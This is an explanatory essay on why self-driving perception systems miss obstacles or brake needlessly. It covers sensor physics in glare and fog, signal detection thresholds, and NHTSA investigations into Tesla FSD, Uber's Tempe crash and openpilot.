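In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five experts check 676 apparent mistakes by one strong model on part of the ImageNet test. In 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the experts judged 41% of those to be major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle, an error that no limit on sensing forces a system to make.

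In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters also found fewer clear mistakes as models improved, though they could not decide about some images. Together, these studies support the optimists on this test, because most of the error that looks impossible to remove comes from bad labels or a badly posed question, and much of the rest can be fixed.

But the sorting is not exact. Guo compared two independent relabelings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. For self-driving cars, missing labels are more worrying than wrong ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,835 unlabeled objects in the training part of Pascal VOC, a standard dataset for locating objects, and only 29 objects with the wrong class. Many of the unlabeled objects were small. If driving data has the same gaps, a system may be penalized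 for a false alarm when it correctly detects a distant pedestrian, and may lose no points when it misses one.

### Do harder tasks bring new errors?

A broader argument for permanent error rests on how people use AI systems rather than on sensors. People tend to give a system the hardest tasks it can handle, and when it improves, they move it on to harder ones, where it fails again. On this view, even a superintelligent system would keep making mistakes, because somebody would always ask it for something near the limit of its abilities.

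Research on image recognition fits this pattern fairly well. Guo describes how, when models master a test, researchers often build the next one from images that models still get wrong. Error rates on the newest tests are therefore high by design. Some of that difficulty is spurious. In ImageNet-Hard, which researchers built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Harder questions can also have a higher minimum error rate. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 8.0% for using reviewers' scores to predict which papers a machine learning conference would accept in 2023, more than twice their estimate for clothing.

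Something similar could happen on the road. A driverless service might make 10 dangerous errors per 100 million miles in clear weather. In snow it would make ten times as many, so the company keeps its cars at home when it snows. Engineers then cut both rates tenfold, and the company starts to drive half its miles in snow. Its overall rate falls to 5.5 errors per 100 million miles, a drop of less than half, even though the software makes only a tenth as many errors per mile in each kind of weather.

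But this argument gives no reason to think that any particular error is permanent. In the example, clear-weather errors fell by 90% and stayed down after the company took on snow. Detecting a trailer in daylight does not get harder because the same software can now also drive at night. Whether total errors keep coming back depends on how quickly the operator expands, which is a business decision that a regulator can limit. A company can also retreat from a hard task, as Tesla's shorter night hours in Austin show. The argument is still plausible as a forecast of what companies will do, and it is a good reason to distrust error rates that mix old and new conditions.

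### A floor belongs to one set of sensors and one question

The main reply to the structural view is that it doesn't establish how high the minimum error rate is. Any real sensor probably has a minimum above zero, since fog and random variation in the incoming light affect even a perfect camera. But a low enough minimum would satisfy almost anyone who says that errors will become rare.

Whether an error floor is low enough depends, again, on what the errors are counted against. If a car's software judged 10,000 patches per mile, a floor of 3 errors per million patches would mean three errors every 100 miles. Perhaps most would be harmless, but the error rate per patch has to be extremely small for the rate per mile to be small.

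The error floor also depends on the question. Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph of a snake that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper, a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. The floor may be high for deciding which of the two species the photograph shows, but it is close to zero for deciding whether it shows a snake. Of the real mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, 78% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. A car seldom has to make such fine distinctions. It can brake for a trailer once it detects something large and solid in the way, and identify the kind of vehicle later.

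New information can lower the minimum error rate even when the question stays the same. The annotators identified the snake as a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In the 2022 review, experts recognized a bridge in the background of a picture, then confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by looking up that city's taxis, whose appearance they could not have learned from the picture alone.

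For a car, the extra information would come from another sensor or a later look. Suppose that 10,000 of the ambiguous bright patches include 300 trailers, and that a radar detects 270 of those trailers but also reports an object in 97 of the 9,700 patches of sky. Software that follows the radar misses 30 trailers and raises 97 false alarms, so the floor falls from 3% to 1.27%. If the radar detected the same 270 trailers but reported an object in 485 patches of sky, the floor would stay at 3%. A patch with a radar detection would still be sky more often than trailer, so the most accurate rule would be to ignore the radar.

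An extra sensor cannot raise the minimum possible error, because the software can ignore it. How much it lowers that minimum depends on how well it distinguishes scenes that the existing sensors confuse. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) calculates separate Bayes errors for one view and for two views of the same thing, and its two-view calculation assumes that the noise in one view is unrelated to the noise in the other. Consecutive camera frames often violate that assumption. A white trailer that blends into the sky in one frame will probably blend into it in the next, so a hundred frames may contain little more information than one. Driving closer helps more because the trailer grows in the image until its wheels and the gap beneath it become visible. The image is then no longer ambiguous, but the car may not have room to stop.

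## How close today's systems are to the physical limits of sensing

Physics limits how early a car could detect a pale trailer against a pale sky. A camera collects a finite amount of light, sometimes through fog, and records nothing about what stands behind a parked van. Better software can help less the closer today's cars are to these limits. In daylight and clear air, the software still seems to leave much of the information from the cameras unused. Software improvements can help less in dense fog or when a pedestrian is hidden, because the cameras collect little or no information about the hazard.

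### Photon noise and the Williston trailer

Light arrives as separate photons at random times. During an exposure, a camera pixel converts photons into electrons and measures how many it has collected. If the average count is N, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. The noise is therefore about 100 electrons, or 1%, at an average count of 10,000, and about 10 electrons, or 10%, at an average count of 100. Better engineering cannot remove this variation because it comes from the light itself.

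No image of the Williston crash survives, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the sky gave 10,000 electrons per pixel and the trailer was 2% darker, at 9,800. The difference is 200 electrons and the noise is 100. The sensitivity, or d′, is the difference between the "object" and "no object" signals divided by the noise. For a single pixel d′ is 2, which is too low to be reliable, because a cutoff halfway between the two brightnesses would misclassify about one pixel in six.

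But a trailer covers many pixels. Seen broadside from 200 meters by a camera with about 26 pixels per degree, a semitrailer fills roughly 120 by 20 pixels, or 2,400. Adding up n pixels multiplies the difference by n but the noise by only √n, because random variations partly cancel. For the whole object,

d′ = C·√(N·n)

where C is the contrast. With C at 0.02, N at 10,000 and n at 2,400, d′ is 98. At a d′ of 6, the halfway cutoff already fails only about once in 700 tries, and at 98 photon noise would practically never cause an error.

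This assumes that the software is given the sky's expected brightness. If it has to estimate that from an equal area of sky next to the trailer, d′ drops to 69, still far more than enough. At 74 mph, the car would have been six seconds away.

Photon noise therefore did not hide the trailer. Real skies have clouds and gradients that vary in brightness by more than 2%, so software also has to tell a pale rectangle from a pale cloud. That is much harder than detecting the trailer above the noise, but it depends on recognizing shapes, which training can improve.

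Photon noise matters more at night. A kitten 40 meters away might fill 50 pixels and be 20% brighter than the road. If each pixel collects 20 electrons, the detectability index d′ is about 6. If each collects two, d′ falls to 2, and noise from the camera's electronics lowers it further. A longer exposure would collect more light but would blur anything that moves.

### Overexposure and glare

The trailer's image could have vanished completely in one way, through saturation of the pixels. A pixel can hold only so many electrons, and once full it gives the same maximum reading however much more light arrives. If the exposure was long enough for both the sky and the trailer to reach that maximum, the difference between them was zero in every pixel. Adding up the differences across all 2,400 pixels would still give zero, so the information would have been lost before any software ran. This would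 fit Tesla's account of the crash, but nobody can now check it.

Engineers can usually prevent overexposure. A pixel that holds 30,000 electrons and has electronic noise of 3 electrons covers a brightness range of about 10,000 to 1. The brightness range of a road with a low sun and deep shadows can exceed 1,000,000 to 1. Cameras can widen their range by combining long and short exposures, at least outside the small area around the sun.

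Glare also affects parts of the image away from the sun, because dust, scratches and water on the glass scatter sunlight across the picture. Suppose this scattered light adds 90,000 electrons to the 10,000 each pixel would otherwise collect. The camera has to cut its exposure tenfold to keep its pixels from filling up. Each pixel then collects 10,000 electrons again, but nine tenths of them come from scattered light, and the difference between trailer and sky shrinks from 200 electrons to 20. For the whole trailer, d′ falls from 98 to about 10, so the trailer should still be detectable. For an equally faint object that covers only 25 pixels, d′ falls from 10 to 1, which makes the object practically undetectable.

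### Resolution at a distance

With the same camera, an object twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. A pedestrian who covers about 730 pixels at 50 meters covers about 46 at 200. Forty-six pixels may be enough to show that something is there but too few to tell a person from a signpost.

The camera in the example resolves much less detail than optics allows. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, limits a lens 3 millimeters wide to details of about 0.013 degrees. Each pixel covers 0.039 degrees, so pixels could be three times finer in each direction before diffraction became the limit. A person with normal eyesight resolves details of about 0.017 degrees, more than twice as fine as this camera's pixels.

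Finer pixels don't make the trailer easier to detect against photon noise, because the same light is spread over more of them. Four times as many pixels with 2,500 electrons each give the same d′ of 98. Finer pixels do show more of the trailer's shape, such as the wheels and the gap underneath, and show it from farther away.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light in all directions. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight takes its place, so the car fades into gray. Its contrast falls exponentially with distance:

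C = C₀·e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which full contrast drops to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In thick fog with a visibility of 50 meters, β is 0.06 per meter.

The table shows what the same camera would get from the back of a car that has full contrast close up. The camera still collects 10,000 electrons per pixel.

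| Distance | Contrast left | Pixels on the car | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 5% | 2,300 | 240 |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 580 | 6 |
| 150 m | 0.012% | 260 | 0.2 |

At 150 meters, the car changes each pixel's signal by about one electron in 10,000, while the noise is 100 electrons. With a d′ of 0.2, even ideal software would correctly judge whether the car is there only 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

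A better camera would help only a little in fog. Collecting a hundred times as much light would raise d′ tenfold at every distance, but would move the point where d′ is 6 only from 100 meters to about 133. These figures are optimistic because they include only photon noise. At 100 meters, the car's brightness differs from that of the surrounding fog by a quarter of one percent, and uneven fog or a film of dirt on the lens can easily cause larger variations. Real software therefore probably stops detecting the car well short of 100 meters.

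### Slowing down

A car can cope with a short view if it can stop within the distance it sees. The next table assumes that the software takes half a second to respond and the car then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 29 m |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 61 m |
| 60 mph | 65 m | 103 m |
| 74 mph | 95 m | 153 m |

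If the camera could really detect a stopped car at 100 meters in this fog, 74 mph would be just slow enough to stop in time on a dry road, but 60 mph would be slightly too fast on a wet one. If it can detect the car only at 50 meters, the highest safe speeds are about 52 mph on a dry road and 40 mph on a wet one.

A self-driving car can avoid crashing in fog by slowing down, even though the physical limit on its sensors stays the same. Driving ten miles of wet, foggy road at 40 mph instead of 60 takes five minutes longer. Slowing down also carries some risk, because a highway driver who has not adjusted to the fog may hit the slow car from behind. And it works only if the software accurately estimates how far the sensors can see.

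Slowing down helps much less when someone steps out from behind an obstruction. If a child appears from behind a parked van 10 meters ahead, a car on a dry road can stop in time from just under 20 mph. If the child appears 3 meters ahead, the car can stop in time only from about 9 mph or less. There would be few such collisions if every car passed every parked van at 9 mph, but hardly anyone would accept that. Software can reduce the risk by slowing near schools or by noticing feet under the van. When there is no such clue, neither a human driver nor a model of any size can detect the child, because no light from the child reaches the car.

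### Which limits also apply to lidar and radar

Lidar supplies its own light and radar uses radio waves, so each avoids some of a camera's limits. The resolution figures below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Limit | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | Yes, mostly in the dark | Yes, mostly at long range | No, heat in the receiver sets the noise |
| Saturation | Sun and headlights | Highly reflective signs | Strong echoes can mask weak ones nearby |
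| Detail at 100 m | About 7 cm | About 17 cm | About 4 m |
| Fog | Strong effect | Strong effect | Slight effect |
| Glare | Strong effect | Some added noise | None |
| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some echoes pass under vehicles |

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. That is about right for radar, but it understates the effect of fog on lidar, whose light has to cross the fog twice. In the fog of the example, the echo from a car 100 meters away would be about 6 millionths as strong as in clear air.

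Radar waves in cars are about 4 millimeters long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. The long wavelength also makes it harder to measure an object's direction precisely. An antenna 10 centimeters wide resolves about 2 degrees, which at 100 meters is wider than a traffic lane. This makes it harder for a simple radar to tell a trailer across the road from an overhead sign. Whether adding radar to a camera would prevent many crashes depends on how often both fail at the same time.

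### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Nine Teslas using FSD (Supervised) crashed after they did not slow down in poor visibility. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

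NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the agency's analysis, counts nine incidents, one of them fatal, and lists six more that the agency has yet to examine. Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect degraded camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In each of the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

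The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Jalopnik reports that the car struck a pedestrian. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

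The cameras had not necessarily reached a physical limit in the other six, because Tesla assessed one update to its warning software, not the best that any software could have done with the same images. Outsiders would need the recordings to know whether the images contained enough information, but Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page are either redacted or are requests from Tesla for redaction.

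Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give an error rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles these cars drove in fog or glare with FSD on. NHTSA also believes such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

NHTSA has since asked for much of the missing information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests. The agency asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asked for vehicle mileage by month and driving mode, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limitations of a camera-only system. The document's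 contents are not public, so its title is weak evidence. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline of the Tesla investigations gives no outcome for EA26002.

### Failing to notice that the cameras cannot see

The defect NHTSA alleges is that the software failed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, not the poor visibility itself. The physics above limits these two failures very differently.

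Noticing fog is much easier than detecting a car through it. The car in the example, at 150 meters, changes the signal by one electron in 10,000, but the fog washes out thousands of pixels and makes lane markings, guardrails and trees all fade with distance in the same way. Overexposure is even easier to notice, because the software can count the pixels stuck at their maximum. An accurate description of the scene would then be "unknown beyond 60 meters" instead of "clear road". A car relying on that description would still miss a vehicle 120 meters ahead, but this would do no harm if the planning software slowed the car to suit the shorter range.

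Some cases are harder, such as a patch of glare that may cover one vehicle and leave the rest of the image sharp. A snow-covered plain lacks detail even on a clear day, so it can resemble fog. Electrek also describes condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which the system sometimes fails to detect. So this kind of error probably can't be eliminated entirely either. But NHTSA's examples are glare, fog and airborne dust, which it calls relatively common. A person looking at the camera's picture would usually notice them, so the failures look more like unfinished engineering than a physical limit.

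The warning also has to come early. At 60 mph, a supervising driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking travels 67 meters before braking and another 51 while stopping on a dry road, 118 meters in all. In the example's fog, the camera could not reliably detect a stopped car from that far away. A warning triggered by losing sight of the car ahead would come too late, so the software has to warn the driver in response to the fog itself.

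In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what testing Tesla did on drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

### Photon counting and Tesla's other answers

Tesla's main technical answer is "direct photon-counting", which supposedly eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed this as a breakthrough, according to NHTSA's closing report on the earlier stage of the investigation.

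Every digital camera in effect counts photons, by measuring the charge they release. The phrase suggests that Tesla's network works from these raw measurements instead of a finished picture, which could well help. An ordinary image might squeeze a brightness range of a million to one into 256 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each step is a change of about 5%. A trailer that differs from the sky by 2% could then end up at the same level as the sky. The raw measurements would preserve this difference, which the sensor can easily detect.

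However, they would not recover anything from a pixel that was already full, remove the noise that scattered sunlight adds, or restore contrast lost to fog or dust before the light reached the lens. "Eliminates" is therefore too strong a word for glare, and the claim does not cover the other conditions in the investigation. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars have the feature, what tests the company ran and whether the feature would have improved detection in the crashes.

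Musk has also defended removing radar. Electrek (2026) quotes him as writing that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that the "probability of safety will be higher with pure vision". This may have been true of Tesla's software at the time, if it combined the two sensors badly, but an extra sensor cannot make the best possible software perform worse.

Some of Tesla's public claims exceed what any camera can do. NHTSA's July letter quotes a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes Musk's reply to someone who had said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency has asked Tesla whether these statements are accurate. They could be true of a car that slows to a crawl or stops when necessary, but no camera can see 150 meters through the fog in the example.

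Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD (Supervised) on 21 November 2026. AutoSpies' *WATCH! You Think GTA 6 Looks Cool?* (2026) lists improvements including more natural speed handling in bad weather and better detection of small animals and debris. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that the company has not explained how it calculated the figure. Even a correct average could hide a lack of progress in fog, because fog makes up a small part of most people's driving.

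Tesla's driverless Cybercab normally has no steering wheel or pedals. Its guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the car's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Such a car has no driver to warn, so its software has to recognize fog and slow down on its own.

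## Why fewer missed objects can mean more false alarms

When the evidence for an obstacle is weak, a car's software still has to brake or drive on. Engineers can set it to brake on weaker evidence so it misses fewer real obstacles, but it will then brake more often for shadows, signs and bridges. To reduce both kinds of error, they have to give the software better evidence or improve how it uses the evidence it has. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar and human observers, quantifies the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

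### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the software turns all its sensor data about the road ahead into a single score, which tends to be higher when there is an obstacle. Noise, shadows and odd shapes make the score vary even on a clear road. Say the clear-road scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. With an obstacle ahead, the scores have the same spread around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′.

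The software reports an obstacle when the score is above a threshold, t. It misses the obstacles that score below t, and it raises a false alarm whenever a clear road scores above t:

miss rate = Φ(t − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a d′ of 4 and the threshold halfway between the averages, at 2, the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 2.3%. To miss only 1% of obstacles, engineers have to lower the threshold to 1.67, and the software then raises a false alarm on 4.7% of clear roads. To miss only 0.1%, they have to lower it to 0.91, which raises the false alarm rate to 18%.

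The table gives the false alarm rate that goes with each miss rate.

| Obstacles missed | False alarms at d′ = 4 | At d′ = 6 | At d′ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.012% | 1 in 144 million |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.18% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.01% | 39% | 1.1% | 1 in 108,000 |

Moving the threshold only moves the software up or down within a column, while a higher d′ moves it to a column where both error rates can be lower. If d′ doubles from 4 to 8, the software can miss 0.01% of obstacles instead of 1%, while its false alarm rate falls from 4.7% to about 0.001%.

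The smallest numbers in the table are the least reliable because they depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to fit the curves. Suppose one trailer in 1,000 is so overexposed that it scores like a clear road. With any threshold that keeps false alarms low, the software will miss at least about 0.1% of trailers, even if d′ is very large for all the others.

### Most alarms are false when hazards are rare

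A car spends nearly all its time on clear road, so even a false alarm rate of 4.7% produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose an obstacle is present in 1 of every 10,000 judgments the software makes, or 1,000 times in 10 million judgments. With a d′ of 4 and a miss rate of 1%, the software detects 990 of those obstacles and raises about 470,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 480 is real.

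In general, if p is the share of judgments with an obstacle, H the share of obstacles detected and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·H / (p·H + (1 − p)·F)

At a d′ of 8 and a miss rate of 0.01%, the same 10 million judgments produce about 93 false alarms, and more than nine in ten alarms are real. If only one judgment in a million involves an obstacle, there are just 10 obstacles but still about 93 false alarms. About nine in ten alarms are then false, even though the software's d′ and miss rate haven't changed.

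Software that checks the road ten times a second makes 600 checks per mile at 60 mph. If it braked whenever a single check scored above the threshold, a false alarm rate of 1 in 108,000 checks would make it brake for nothing about every 180 miles, and many drivers would switch it off.

### What a crash costs and what needless braking costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. The software should brake when the expected cost of driving on is higher than the expected cost of braking. With equal bell curves, this gives

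t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the number of clear-road judgments per obstacle, multiplied by the cost of needless braking and divided by the cost of a miss. Rare obstacles and costly braking raise β and therefore the threshold, while costly crashes lower it.

If clear-road judgments are a million times as common as obstacles and a miss is a million times as bad as needless braking, β is 1 and the best threshold is halfway. If needless braking then becomes a hundred times worse, perhaps because a truck is following closely, the best threshold for a d′ of 4 rises from 2 to 3.15 and the miss rate rises from 2.3% to 20%. With a d′ of 8, the miss rate rises only from 0.003% to 0.03%. So engineers who have weighed the harms correctly may still build a car that misses one obstacle in five, if its sensors and software separate obstacles from clear road poorly. Human searchers also tend to miss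 more targets when targets are rare.

A supervising driver raises the best threshold, just as more harmful braking does. If the driver catches 99 of every 100 misses, a miss does a hundredth as much harm on average, β rises a hundredfold, and the best threshold at a d′ of 4 again lets the software miss 20% of obstacles. That threshold is reasonable only while drivers catch 99 in 100. If designers overestimate how attentive drivers are, they will set the threshold too high.

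### Overhead signs and the Tesla radar

Musk explained the Williston crash by saying that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead sign, which is an example of a high threshold. A simple radar confuses crossing trailers with overhead signs partly because its resolution is coarse, but also because both are large and reflect strongly. Measuring how fast they get closer doesn't distinguish them either, because a trailer moving straight across the car's path gets closer at the car's own speed, just as a fixed sign does.

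The radar could use height to tell them apart, but only at close range. The lower edge of a sign 5 meters above the road is less than 3 degrees above the level of a radar in the bumper at 100 meters, and more than 8 degrees above it at 30 meters. So d′ rises as the car approaches. But a car at 74 mph needs about 95 meters to stop on a dry road, so to stop in time it must start braking while the two are still hard to distinguish.

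An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why engineers might choose to ignore such echoes. Suppose a car passes one overhead sign per mile and meets a crossing trailer once in 10 million miles. Suppose also that hitting a trailer is a million times as bad as braking for a sign, and that d′ is 2. Then β is 10, and at the best threshold the car misses 56% of trailers and still brakes for one sign in 64. To miss only 1% of trailers, it would have to brake for 63% of signs, or about once every 1.6 miles.

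The Tesla was set to brake automatically only if its camera and radar agreed. This rule also reduced false alarms but increased misses. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if both sensors report an obstacle | 19% | 0.01% |
| Brake if either does | 1% | 2% |

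Engineers can improve on both rules by weighing how strong each sensor's evidence is. They can also add other information, such as a map of overhead signs. A car with this map can treat an echo from anywhere else as more likely to come from an obstacle, which raises d′ without a new radar.

### Tempe: a one-second delay to suppress false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The woman was pushing a bicycle, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the NTSB's report on the crash.

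The system detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. But Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that it kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and quotes the NTSB as saying that these changes left the system unable to predict her path correctly. Rappler quotes the agency's finding that the system never "classified her as a pedestrian". The system also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. This was a perception error even though the sensors picked her up in time, because the car's description of the scene did not include a person walking into its lane.

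The system recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent extreme maneuvers after false alarms, Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression," which delayed any planned braking for one second while alerting the safety driver, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post by PBL on a system safety mailing list, points out that this left a fifth of a second for emergency braking.

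For example, a car traveling at 40 mph is about 21 meters from a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before it would reach her. If it immediately brakes at 7 m/s², it hits her at about 10 mph. If it waits one second before braking, it hits her at about 37 mph. The delay would have been harmless after a false alarm, which was presumably the usual case in testing, but here it used up most of the time in which braking could have helped.

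Uber was relying on the safety driver to act during that second, but she was watching a video, as Fortune (2019) reports. Less than five months earlier, the company had gone from two safety drivers in each test car to one. Removing the second driver made a miss more dangerous, which under the theory is a reason to brake on weaker evidence.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This supports the optimists, because it suggests that better processing could have detected her properly. However, this is the company's own claim about a case its engineers already knew, and it doesn't cover how often the new version braked for nothing. Engineers could also have made the system detect her earlier just by lowering a threshold.

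### Phantom braking

Tesla drivers have reported the opposite error, "phantom braking", in which a car on cruise control or Autopilot suddenly slows for no visible reason. NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 416,000 cars in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). IoT World Today's *Hundreds of Tesla Owners Report Phantom Braking* (2022) reports that the agency had 758 complaints by the time it wrote to Tesla on 4 May.

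NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the case by then covered 695,000 cars, with 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, and they usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency identified no collisions and judged the hazard to be low, but it said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

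These figures suggest roughly how much harm false alarms do. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, none of them involving a crash. If these were independent events and drivers would have reported any crash, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in about 8,600 such events causes a crash. If crashes were the only harm, preventing one collision would then outweigh at least 8,600 episodes of phantom braking. That is a strong argument for a low threshold, but it applies only to moderate slowing that a driver can override. A full emergency stop on a busy highway is more dangerous, and a driver who stops trusting the system may turn it off.

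NHTSA reports that incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released updates in February and March 2022 that addressed unexpected slowing. The decline is large enough to take seriously, but complaints also rose and fell with publicity, such as news of a recall or the investigation, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

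But fewer false alarms can come from a higher d′ or merely from a higher threshold, and complaints about phantom braking do not show which. Telling them apart requires measuring misses over the same period, so the question about misses that NHTSA asked Tesla in the poor-visibility investigation matters here too.

NHTSA found that some of the pattern in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This casts some doubt on Musk's claim that radar made the combined signal noisier, because complaints should have fallen when radar was removed if it had been the main source of needless braking. But complaints later fell to almost nothing, which suggests that a camera-only system can avoid most phantom braking, though perhaps by missing more objects.

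Needless braking also happens outside cruise control. NHTSA opened two more investigations in 2025. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), opened in January, lists 106 reports, and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), opened in October, lists 32.

### Cars still hit stopped vehicles

Ten years after Williston, cars with driver assistance still run into vehicles stopped in their lane. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that five cars running the company's openpilot software hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices.

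In February 2026, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot.

Nobody has established the cause of these crashes. Lambert quotes NHTSA's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", which covers both perception errors and planning errors. The agency has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but has not yet determined which hardware and software each car was using. The company warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control, and tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times, so inattention may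 have played a part too.

Other companies' systems have had similar failures. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver assistance system, failed to stop for stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. NHTSA investigated the self-driving company Avride and reviewed crash videos that include cars failing to slow or stop for slow-moving or stopped vehicles.

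A high threshold could explain some of these crashes. Signs, guardrails and cars parked on the shoulder are also stationary, so a system that brakes readily for stationary objects will raise many false alarms. Engineers may respond by requiring stronger evidence before the system brakes. But a low d′ or a planning fault could produce the same crashes. The crashes also don't give an error rate, because no one has published how many stopped vehicles these systems encountered and avoided. They are evidence that the problem persists, but they don't show that it is still as common as it was in 2016.

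### Adding up frames

Optimists rightly point out that a car does not have to decide from one image, because a tracking system can add up evidence over many frames. If the errors in different frames are unrelated, n frames multiply d′ by √n, for the same reason that adding up pixels does. With a d′ of 2 per frame, 16 frames give a d′ of 8. At the halfway threshold, both error rates then drop from 16% to about 1 in 32,000.

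This works much less well when errors persist from frame to frame. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two frames, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every frame has the same error. Then

d′ after n frames = d′·√(n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

However many frames the car collects, the result stays below d′/√ρ. The next table starts from a d′ of 2 per frame.

| Correlation, ρ | d′ after 16 frames | After 100 frames | Upper limit |
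|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the software still makes each kind of error about 8% of the time after 16 frames, and 84 more frames barely lower that rate. Collecting 16 frames at ten frames a second also takes 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels 53 meters.

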